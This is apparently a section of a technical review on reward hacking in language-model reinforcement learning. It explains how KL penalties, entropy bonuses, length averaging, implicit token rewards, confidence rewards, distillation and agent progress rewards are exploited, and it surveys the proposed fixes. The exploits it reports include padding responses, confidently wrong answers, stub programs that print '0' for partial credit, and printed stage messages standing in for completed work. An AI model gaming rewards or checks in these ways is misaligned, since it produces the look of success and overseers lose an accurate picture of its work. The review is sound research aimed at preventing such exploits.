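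### Adding up or averaging

The effect on length depends on where the trainer puts the term. PPO training from human feedback usually puts the KL penalty in the reward, where the charges add up over the response. GRPO puts it in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, and averages it over the response's tokens. The table assumes β = 0.05 with a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, and α = 0.01 with an entropy of 0.5 nats per token. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

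| Term | 200 tokens, in the reward | 500 tokens, in the reward | Any length, averaged in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | −1.0 | −2.5 | −0.005 |
| Entropy bonus | +1.0 | +2.5 | +0.005 |

A verifiable reward is often 1 for a correct answer. At these settings, 200 tokens of mild divergence cancel that reward, and 500 tokens of mild uncertainty add as much reward as two and a half correct answers. Coefficients in current use can be much smaller. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, gives DeepSeek-R1's KL coefficient as 0.001, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek used GRPO, so the KL term was in the loss. If it had been in the reward, a response of the maximum length would still have had a penalty of 3.3 at 0.1 nats per token.

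A KL term also assigns credit differently in the loss than in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the loss, the term penalizes each token only for its own divergence. In the reward, it also penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token. Only the reward version therefore gives a policy credit for the penalties it avoids by ending its response early.

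### Which length the best policy prefers

A KL penalty in the reward looks like a charge on length, but it is a charge on divergence. A policy that writes 1,000 tokens exactly as the reference model would pays nothing on average. Yao and colleagues work out which policy is best when the objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence. If R(y) is the reward for a response y, the solution is

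best probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Taking logarithms shows that, under the optimal policy, the reward after the penalty, R(y) − β × log(policy probability / reference probability), is the same for every response, whatever its length. With β = 0.05, the odds of a correct answer worth 1 against a wrong one worth 0 are about 485 million times what they were under the reference model. But the odds between correct answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens are the same as under the reference model.

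The entropy bonus is a special case of the same objective. If the reference model gave every possible string the same probability, the divergence would be a constant minus the policy's entropy, so penalising one would be the same as rewarding the other. The best policy is then

best probability of y ∝ exp(R(y) / α)

An entropy bonus on whole strings gives equal weight to strings with equal reward, so longer lengths gain weight because they contain more strings. Qwen2.5-7B chooses from 152,064 tokens, so each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 152,064. At α = 0.01, a reward of 1 multiplies a string's weight by exp(100), about the same factor by which 8.4 extra tokens multiply the number of strings. Wrong strings would therefore outweigh right ones nine tokens shorter, even if every string of the shorter length were right. Without a token limit, the total weight is infinite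 and no best policy exists. With a limit, nearly all the weight is on strings that reach it. The best policy may still answer correctly, but only after filling the available space with random tokens.

### When the penalty pays the policy

These results assume that the policy samples from its own probabilities. In that case, the average log-ratio can't be negative, although the log-ratio of a single token can. If the policy gives a token half the probability that the reference model does, sampling that token adds 0.69 × β to the reward, or about 0.035 at β = 0.05. The policy can't gain from this on average, because it samples such tokens too rarely to offset the penalties on other tokens.

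Restricted sampling breaks this balance. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes two ways a policy can drive the KL term negative and collect a reward from it, which is often easier than learning the task.

The first is top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens. Suppose the reference model gives its top 50 tokens 98% of the probability. The policy can halve the probability of each of these tokens, to 49% in total, and spread the rest over 150,000 tokens that the sampler never picks. Each sampled token then adds about 0.035 to the reward, so the reward grows with length and reaches 6.9 at 200 tokens.

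The second is a forced minimum length, which blocks the token that ends the response until the text is long enough. The policy can exploit this by making the blocked end token very likely. If it puts 90% of its probability there, every other token has about a tenth of its usual probability. Each sampled token adds about 0.115 to the reward, so 100 forced tokens add 11.5, even though the text up to that point is no different from the reference model's. Hugging Face describes the opposite exploit, with the end token very unlikely and all others very likely, but by its own formula that would make the penalty positive and lower the reward.

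The recommended remedy is to sample without restrictions, with top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and the minimum length all turned off. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, so it can be exploited in the same way as top-k sampling. Another remedy, used in *DeepSeekMath*, is to estimate the divergence as u − 1 − log(u), where u is the reference probability divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative, and under unrestricted sampling it has the same average as the log-ratio. In the top-k example, u is 2, so each token receives a penalty of 0.015 instead of a reward of 0.035.

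When the trainer sums that estimate over the rest of the response, every token adds a penalty that no other token can offset. Yao and colleagues tried to correct this by subtracting the batch's average divergence for each remaining token. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance of solving a MATH problem in 16 attempts fell from 84.8% to 68.3%. They suggest the correction was too coarse. It may also have rewarded length, since any token that diverged less than average now received a small reward.

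### Loops are almost free

Even with pure sampling, the KL penalty does little to discourage repetitive text. After several repeats, the reference model assigns the next copy almost as high a probability as the policy does. If the policy gives the next token a probability of 0.999 and the reference model gives it 0.998, that token adds about 0.001 nats to the sampled divergence. At β = 0.05, a thousand such tokens incur a total penalty of 0.05, compared with 5 for a thousand tokens at 0.1 nats each.

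The KL penalty is larger for starting a loop than for continuing it. If the reference model would repeat the passage only one time in a thousand and the policy always does, the penalty is about 0.35, but it applies only once or a few times. Suppose the policy is trained on summed step scores and each 20-token copy earns 0.9. Fifty copies then earn 45 and incur a total penalty of about 0.4. The KL penalty hardly deters this kind of padding, so a direct penalty on repeated text, like the one Yeo and colleagues used, is better suited to preventing it.

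*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) suggests the opposite, that repetitive text probably diverges more from the starting model and that the KL penalty therefore discourages it. This could be true of the outputs in that study, which averaged 60 to 260 tokens. The penalty for entering a loop makes up most of the total in a short text, but very little of it in a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

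### What KL penalties did to length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO, with a KL penalty in the reward, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of task: answering general questions at length (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). They raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 and, in separate runs, replaced the learned reward model with a reward for coming close to a target length. The table gives the average output length in tokens.

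| Task | Before RL | Learned reward, β = 0.04 | Learned reward, β = 0.12 | Length reward, with KL penalty | Length reward, no KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 118 | 167 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 252 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 163 |

The larger coefficient brought WebGPT answers most of the way back to their original length and barely changed the other two. No setting produced outputs shorter than the starting model's. This fits a pull towards the reference model better than a general preference for short text. Simulated annotators preferred outputs trained with the larger coefficient to those from standard PPO in only 43% to 45% of comparisons.

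In the runs with a length reward, the dialogue model trained without the KL penalty overshot its target of 120 tokens, and annotators preferred its outputs to the starting model's only 51% of the time. With the penalty, the outputs were shorter and annotators preferred them 64% of the time.

Later work on reasoning models mostly found that the KL penalty limited growth in response length. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Jingcheng Hu, Yinmin Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and verifiable rewards. Adding a KL term to either the loss or the reward slowed the growth of both length and accuracy, and their final recipe uses neither a KL term nor an entropy bonus. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a stronger effect from a coefficient of only 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference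 model until the KL divergence between them was close to zero, so the developers set the coefficient to 0.

In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trains models to translate, responses grew longer without the KL penalty. Most of the gain in translation quality came before the responses lengthened, so longer responses do not explain most of the improvement.

Many projects have dropped the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists six that trained without it and two that kept it and still improved substantially. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for dropping it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that a learned reward model can judge, and this protection is unnecessary when a rule checks the answer. The same reasoning supports keeping the penalty when the reward comes from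 a PRM, which is a learned model.

Training can collapse without a KL penalty, even when rewards are verifiable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that this happened easily and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

In GRPO, subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before normalisation ruins training. When Yao and colleagues tried this on Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, all three collapsed. They explain that dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the penalty along with the reward. The scaling is about five times as strong on a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time as on one that it solves half the time. If all the responses in a group are right, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and normalisation scales those differences up to the usual spread of rewards.

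Their alternative normalises the verifiable reward first, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios for each token and all later ones from that token's advantage. With this method, the largest model had a 63.9% chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem in 16 attempts, compared with 53.1% without a KL term and 51.3% with the term in the loss. On the 4-billion-parameter model, putting the term in the loss did better, at 46.5% against 41.1%.

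### What entropy bonuses did to text

Most trainers put the entropy bonus in the loss, so it doesn't accumulate as in the table. It can still lengthen text indirectly. If the bonus makes the policy nearly uniform over a 152,064-token vocabulary, the end token has about a 1 in 152,064 chance at each position, and about 95% of responses run to an 8,192-token limit.

Several groups have found the entropy bonus hard to control. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus coefficient. Entropy fell when the model trained on mathematics alone and grew excessively when it trained on mathematics and code. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy was higher with the bonus than without it, and it spiked after step 1,500.

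*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Junxing Hu, Zicheng Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability of the entropy bonus to vocabulary size. Fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens typically have a probability above one in a million, and the bonus pushes hardest on all the others. A small coefficient barely encourages exploration, while a coefficient of 0.05 degraded the policy towards a uniform distribution. A single stray token can also spoil the rest of a long reasoning trace.

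They tested this explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with the ordinary bonus and 58.1% with a bonus that covered only the likely tokens. The largest gap is about one and a half of the 30 problems, but the direction still fits the explanation. Restricting the bonus to likely tokens removed the harm but barely improved on using no bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar restriction and a coefficient that adjusts itself during training. The *Magistral* team instead dropped the bonus and raised PPO's upper clipping limit, which lets a token's probability rise further in one update.

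These experiments show unstable training and lower accuracy more clearly than longer text, so the derivation is still the main support for the prediction about length. Reversing the sign of the reward, however, made responses much shorter. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it only for confidence in its own text. They compared four measures of confidence, including low entropy, each averaged over the response. Within 100 steps, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while a policy trained on test results still wrote about 5,300. The repetition rate rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. Accuracy improved early, then stalled or fell. These runs had no KL penalty. Training eventually collapsed with all four measures, and the sampling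 temperature and number of responses per prompt affected how quickly this happened.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO has another length effect, which comes from neither regulariser. It averages the loss over each response's tokens, so each token's share of the advantage shrinks as the response grows. In the earlier example, with two right responses out of eight, each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. That is −0.0012 per token in a 500-token response, but only −0.0003 if the response is padded to 2,000 tokens, so the padding weakens the push against the original tokens by three quarters. Among right responses, short ones get the strongest reinforcement per token.

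Padding a wrong answer doesn't raise its reward, so this is a flaw in the update and not an exploit of the scorer, though the two look much the same in a training log. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with GRPO and saw responses keep growing after the reward had levelled off. They argue that people have partly mistaken this growth for better reasoning. They also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so the division may have caused some of the growth in length that the KL terms held back there.

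Other measurements suggest the effect is modest in GRPO. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that right and wrong responses roughly balance within each GRPO update. It finds a stronger bias in a related algorithm, GSPO, which clips updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Wrong answers seem to be the main cause, since *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a policy trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained on right responses alone.

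Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of the response's own length. In their runs, it stopped the runaway growth in response length and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed similar. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, gives every token in the batch equal weight. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both fixes as partial because they apply one fixed weighting to every task.

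Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, which matters for dense rewards. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, that division could turn a reward difference of 0.011 from splitting steps into an advantage of +1. Without it, the advantage would be about 0.005. Liu and colleagues say their analysis also applies to process rewards, but they tested Dr. GRPO only with a reward for correct answers.

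## How are implicit token-level rewards exploited during online training?

A KL penalty subtracts a log-ratio from the reward at every token. Some trainers use a log-ratio as the reward itself, so a token gets a higher reward if it is more probable under a tuned model than under a reference model. This provides a dense reward without step labels, but a policy can also increase the reward by writing in the tuned model's style, in responses of any length, without solving more problems.

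### Reading a reward off two models

Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β gives the reward for which a tuned model would be that policy:

reward for a response = β × log(tuned probability / reference probability) + a constant that depends on the prompt

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this identity to train a language model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token:

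token reward = β × log(tuned probability of the token / reference probability of the token)

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the running total of these terms scores a partial response. The total equals a weighted average of the final rewards the response would get if the reference model finished it. The average gives more weight to completions with higher rewards, especially when β is small. A trainer can therefore score every token using only right-or-wrong labels on whole responses.

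They trained such a scorer on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Labelling individual steps by sampling continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, would have taken about 39 times as much compute. But they tested the scorer only by having it choose among finished solutions, and did not use it to train a policy.

### What the formula rewards

Suppose correct solutions use the word "Therefore" more often than wrong ones, so the tuned model has learned to prefer it. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

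| Next word | Reference model | Tuned model | Log-ratio | Token reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Therefore" | 20% | 40% | +0.69 | +0.035 |
| Any other word | 80% | 60% | −0.29 | −0.014 |

A policy that matches the reference model earns an average of −0.0046 per token, while one that matches the tuned model earns +0.0052. These signs hold for any two models that differ, because the averages are −β and +β times KL divergences, which can't be negative.

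The policy can collect this reward without copying the tuned model exactly. In the example, its average reward is zero when it writes "Therefore" 29% of the time and highest when it always writes the word. If every token offered a similar choice, a 1,000-token response in the tuned model's style would earn 5.2, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A response twice as long would earn twice as much from its tokens.

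Simple repetition earns almost no reward, for the same reason that it incurs almost no KL penalty. Padding earns the most reward when the tuned model assigns it high probability and the reference model assigns it low probability.

*LaSeR* (2025) confirmed the length bias on 32 solutions to one competition problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B generated the solutions and served as the tuned model for scoring them, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference. The running total rose with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher scores. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, so the score is a poor guide to quality.

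*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews similar findings for DPO. The implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the training pairs but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Even after trainers added a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward in 11 of 12 settings. These studies measured finished models, so they establish the bias but don't show a policy lengthening its text to exploit it.

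### Updating the scorer during training

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these token rewards for online training, in a method called PRIME. They started the policy, the tuned model (the scorer) and the reference model as copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, so every token reward was zero at first. Each round has four stages:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems.
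2. A program checks the answers or runs the code, and the trainer drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The scorer computes the token rewards, then trains on the same responses to give right ones a higher total than wrong ones.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards and the verifiable reward together.

To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained another scorer in advance on 500,000 additional responses. When they froze it, it was good at telling right responses from wrong ones at first, but became less accurate as the policy changed. When they updated it in every round, its accuracy rose and the policy did better. The scorer that began as a copy of the policy did best. They plot these results without tabulating them. They don't describe what the policy wrote under the frozen scorer, so the scorer's declining accuracy is a sign of overoptimisation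 but doesn't identify an exploit.

Updating the scorer helps because its new training data reflects the policy's current behavior. If the policy starts writing "Therefore" in wrong solutions too, a frozen scorer keeps rewarding the word. An updated scorer trains on those solutions, which are labeled wrong, and lowers the probability it assigns to the word until the word no longer separates right solutions from wrong ones.

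This protection requires a known answer or a set of tests for every problem. Each round also took 28% longer with PRIME than with the verifiable reward alone (680 seconds versus 531). But PRIME reached the same training accuracy in 40% as many rounds, or about half the time.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 rounds. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, subtracts no baseline. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

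| Algorithm | Verifiable reward only (%) | With token rewards (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

Token rewards helped with all four algorithms. The size of the gain is less certain, because accuracy varied between checkpoints. With RLOO, average accuracy was 36.8% at round 80, 36.5% at round 160 and 41.0% at round 240. In a longer, 800-round run, token rewards outperformed the verifiable reward by 3.7 points.

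### What normalisation and the verifiable reward add

PRIME's default algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the other responses' average reward per token from each token's reward, then sums the results from that token to the end. This removes the simplest length incentive. If every response earns +0.005 per token, each token's adjusted reward is zero, whatever the length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that PRIME doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the scaling that turned tiny step-splitting gains into large advantages in GRPO.

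A different length incentive remains. Suppose the other responses average −0.002 per token. Filler that both models predict perfectly earns zero, which is 0.002 above the average, so 1,000 tokens of it add 2 to the return, as much as two correct answers. If the other responses average +0.002, the same filler subtracts 2 from the return. Filler is therefore rewarded when the policy's ordinary text is closer to the reference model and penalized when it is closer to the tuned one. This follows from the formula, but Cui and colleagues don't report seeing it.

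The raw length incentive seems to have been weak in practice. The REINFORCE version subtracts nothing, so it keeps the full incentive, yet its accuracy after 240 rounds was 1.8 points higher than that of the run without token rewards. This may be because long wrong responses train the scorer to give them lower totals.

The verifiable reward gives correct answers the same advantage however they are worded. Every variant in the table includes this reward, so the experiments don't show how PRIME would behave without it. Exploits are still possible because the token rewards have no fixed limit and can outweigh the verifiable reward.

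PRIME's token rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, although Cui and colleagues argue that they are a form of potential-based shaping, which would provide that guarantee. The rewards are differences between successive running totals, as in potential-based shaping, but PRIME, like the toxicity reward, keeps the final total in the return, where it acts as a second, learned outcome reward.

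In their own experiment, using the running totals only as a baseline for PPO, which can't change the best policy, gave an average accuracy of 36.6%. Adding the token rewards to the return gave 39.4%, even though this doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It probably worked better because the updates kept the scorer's errors small.

### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Training can use a single model's token probabilities as a reward even when the correct answers are unknown. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) introduces Intuitor, which replaces the verifiable reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform at each token, averaged over the response.

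A model's confidence contains some useful information for training. Intuitor, which uses confidence as the reward, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 7,500 training problems in MATH and raised its accuracy on 500 test problems from 54.4% to 61.2%. A policy trained on known answers reached 63.6%. On a coding benchmark, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on known answers lowered it to 8.5%.

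The researchers also tested other ways of rewarding confidence:

| Reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Self-certainty, scored by the current policy | Stable training |
| Self-certainty, scored by the frozen starting model | Responses suddenly lengthened and accuracy collapsed near update 100 |
| Self-certainty, optimised directly as a loss | Early gains, then collapse |
| Low entropy, 1.5-billion-parameter model | The same character in reply to every prompt |
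| Low entropy, 3-billion-parameter model | Similar peak accuracy, then a steady decline and longer responses |
| Log-probability, summed over tokens | Very short responses |
| Log-probability, averaged over tokens | Overlong responses and unstable training |

In the last two rows, sums and averages have the same effects as they do on step scores. A log-probability is never positive, so the sum favours an almost empty response, while the average favours adding predictable text. If a 300-token answer averages −0.3, adding 700 tokens at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.1. But in Jin and colleagues' experiments, rewards for average confidence made responses much shorter. Whether responses grow or shrink depends on whether the policy can raise the average more easily by adding predictable text or by removing uncertain text.

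With a frozen scorer, the policy learned to append a problem it had already solved to its answer, as Rahman and colleagues' policies did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scoring with the current policy prevents this exploit.

Intuitor's scorer updates offer weaker protection than PRIME's because PRIME corrects its scorer with known answers, whereas Intuitor's scorer changes only when the policy does. If the policy becomes more confident in a wrong answer, the scorer does too, and the reward does not correct the error.

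Rahman and colleagues reran Intuitor and found that the reward rose steadily, but after 150 steps accuracy collapsed on 500 MATH problems and two years of AIME problems, even though they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. The policy had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

The two results may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues used 128 problems per update, so one pass through their data took about 59 updates and two passes about 117. Both would end before a collapse that came after 150 updates. Their comparison with the frozen scorer used smaller updates and ran for more than 100, which is better evidence of stability but still from a short run. The model may also matter. Rahman and colleagues' main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and their usual KL penalty was a fifth as strong as Zhao and colleagues'.

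Zhao and colleagues also report trouble with larger models. With their original recipe, a 7-billion-parameter model answered the question and then went on to an unrelated one, even before training, and training made this worse. They stabilised training by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 responses per problem instead of 7. These changes address the early collapse but not the later one in the rerun.

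Using the confidence reward only briefly may be safer. One pass with Intuitor followed by one with known answers reached 67.2% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 64.4% for two passes with known answers, a gap of only about 14 problems. Giving both rewards equal weight throughout did no better than using known answers alone.

### When a teacher supplies the token reward

On-policy distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on its own responses. A stronger model, the teacher, scores each token that the student writes:

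token reward = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

This is the PRIME formula with the policy itself as the reference model. Cui and colleagues tried this and got results similar to those with a fixed reference. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses this formula to score agents' actions.

When the student policy is the reference, the average token reward can't be positive, and it reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher. In theory, the best policy is therefore to copy the teacher. But training uses a limited number of samples, and several groups have found students that learned shortcuts first.

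*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes two ways a student model exploits implicit token-level rewards. In the first, the student adds redundant text until it hits the token limit, and accuracy collapses because the response never reaches an answer. In the second, it stops early, after a short opening that the teacher scores highly. The short response has a strongly positive average reward even though its answer is wrong.

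Averaging can explain the first shortcut, because predictable tokens get a reward of about zero and dilute the penalties on real reasoning. Late tokens tend to get smaller penalties, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) attributes to the fact that the teacher predicts the student's text better when it has a long stretch of that text as context.

Other groups have also seen runaway length:

- *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that response length, repetition and truncation all rose sharply in two models. One still improved modestly at its tasks, while the other got worse.
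- In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), one run had its best score on the 2026 AIME at step 99. By step 155, more than 99% of its responses to contest problems reached the limit of 27,648 tokens, and repetition made up 56% of the text. The untrained student had already hit the limit on 97% of AIME attempts, so the run may have returned to an old habit instead of learning a new one.

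*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that some of this growth in length occurs because base students and post-trained teachers often mark the end of a response with different tokens. Suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives that token 0.0001 and its own end token 0.9. The student then gets a reward of about −9.1 for stopping, even though both models assign a probability of about 0.9 to ending the response. Training therefore suppresses stopping, and responses keep growing. Treating the two tokens as a single stop action when computing the probabilities brought length back to the teacher's level. Letting the decoder stop at either token did not, because the training signal stayed the same.

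### A teacher that has seen the solution

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher also sees information hidden from the student, such as a reference solution. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) trains agents this way in its first round, giving the teacher written feedback on an earlier attempt. That round has no task reward, so a wrong result brings no penalty for tokens the teacher favours.

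The teacher's preferences are an unreliable guide to correctness. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared continuations chosen by the student and by a teacher that had seen the solution, at about 150 points where an attempted solution had gone wrong. The teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 73.7% to 74.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Seeing the solution changed the teacher's token probabilities at all three sizes, so a strong token-level signal does not necessarily lead to more correct answers.

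*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) examined what the teacher was steering towards by letting it continue the text at points of strong disagreement. Some continuations began to correct an error, but others referred explicitly to "the private reasoning DAG", the outline that only the teacher could see. A student that follows the second kind of signal learns to write as if it had information it lacks.

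*Self-Distilled Reasoner* found that stylistic words can also dominate training, because they can show larger disagreements than mathematical words. It clipped the signal at each token, which prevented a decline in performance in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of clipping. At each position, the loss adds up one term for every word the model could write next, and the trainer caps each term at 0.05. If the teacher gives a word a 50% probability and the student gives it 5%, the term is about 1.15, which the cap reduces to 0.05. A capped term is constant and contributes no gradient, so clipping also discards large disagreements about mathematics.

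*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) changes the teacher's role instead. The verifiable reward decides whether training makes a response more or less likely, and the gap between teacher and student only sets how much weight each token gets in that update. Matching the teacher can't make a wrong response more likely, which blocks the short-answer shortcut. The method still relies on known answers, and if the largest gaps fall on stylistic words, those words will get most of the weight in a correct response.

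## How do agents exploit rewards for intermediate progress?

Most of the policies described so far earned dense rewards for text, but an agent can also earn them for turns in which it typically calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, and reads the result. A single outcome reward gives little information about which of these many turns helped, so designers also reward partial progress. They usually reward each useful tool call or search, each test that the agent's work passes, or each turn that a judge finds sensible. As in mathematics, a policy can repeat whatever earns the reward. Because an agent has a limited number of turns, it may use them all to collect progress rewards and never deliver a result.

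### Rewards for tool calls and searches

Some rewards simply count activity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one that gives 1 for the first retry of a search, γ for the second, γ² for the third and so on, provided the response has a valid format. In the listed formula, the reward doesn't depend on whether a retry finds anything. The discount γ only limits the total reward, which can't exceed 10 at γ = 0.9.

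*CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewarding tool calls on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images by writing and running code. One policy earned rewards for right answers and valid format. Another also earned a reward for every successful tool call in runs that ended in a right answer. Across seven benchmarks, the extra reward raised the average number of turns from 1.42 to 2.26 and lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 65.6%. Requiring a right answer didn't prevent the extra calls, probably because the policy could earn more by adding calls on easy questions it would get right anyway.

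The replacement reward depends on how many of the sampled attempts at a question succeed. It multiplies the share of tool calls that ran without error by about 0.68 if no attempt is right, 0.30 if half are right and −0.08 if all are right. A second successful call adds nothing, because the reward uses a share instead of a count. Failed calls also incur a penalty. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, but a small incentive to make trivial calls remains on hard questions. A wrong answer still earns half the reward, so a single trivial call on a question that no attempt solves is worth about 0.34.

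Rewarding a model for making fewer tool calls can produce the opposite exploit. *S1-VL* (2026), a report on a scientific reasoning model, describes a tool-efficiency score that gave full marks for making no calls, and the policy stopped using tools. The developers then added a bonus for making at least one call and changed the efficiency score to give zero for no calls, full marks for one and less for two or more. The policy started using tools again, but this part of the reward is now highest for exactly one call, even when a question needs none or several.

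Rewarding the quality of search results makes it harder to earn reward through empty activity, but a policy can still avoid the intended work. In *SAGE* (2025), a policy rewrote search queries and was rewarded for the quality of the results. Modern search systems already did well with the original query, so the policy copied it. *SAGE* then penalized identical queries, though a policy could avoid the penalty by changing one word.

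*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search only if it makes progress beyond earlier searches. Each of the 14,000 training questions comes with the facts needed to answer it and the passages that support each fact. After every search, the trainer computes the share of facts whose passages the agent has found so far, and rewards any increase over the previous highest share. So repeating a search earns nothing, and the total for a run can't exceed 1.

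A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the outcome reward alone averaged 51.25 on word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Adding the search rewards to the whole run's reward raised the average to 52.64, and crediting each search query separately raised it to 54.34. The second method compares each search with the searches that other runs made at the same point. Because the search reward is never negative, a search that finds nothing new can't score above the average and receive a positive signal, as a neutral step can in step-level GRPO. The drawback is that someone has to identify the supporting passages in advance.

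*SAAS* (2026) instead penalises redundant searches. On questions that need searching, the penalty applies to each search beyond the fewest that any correct run in the group made. It applies only to fully correct answers, so it doesn't push the policy to give up searching on questions it gets wrong, but it also leaves redundant searches in wrong runs unpenalised.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

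Partial progress on a coding problem can be measured by the number of tests a program passes, but rewarding partial progress can also give credit to programs that don't attempt the problem. *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write less common programming languages, tested a partial reward on Lua programs written in a single response. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The policies learned to announce a "draft" and submit programs that ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0".

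Such a program earns 0.2 almost every time, whereas a real attempt can crash and earn nothing. The real attempt earns less on average whenever its chance of crashing is more than four times its chance of being right, which can easily happen while a model is still learning a language. On held-out problems from the training source, the two policies trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for one trained without it. On a second benchmark they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, which overlaps with the 19.9% to 23.0% solved by three runs without partial credit.

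Agents also finish the easy parts of a job and leave the rest. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors over several turns. When asked to fuse several operations into one, the model fused only the simple ones and left costly ones, such as convolutions, to the existing software library, although those were the ones worth optimising. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that still used the library's versions of these operations.

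Designers can also make early progress worth less. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 and passing the tenth adds 0.19, instead of 0.1 each. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives 0.1 for each completed stage, such as loading the data or training the model, but starts failed programs at −10. A program that completes all five stages and then fails gets about −9.5. But the trainer detects each stage by looking for a printed message, which a program could print without doing the work.

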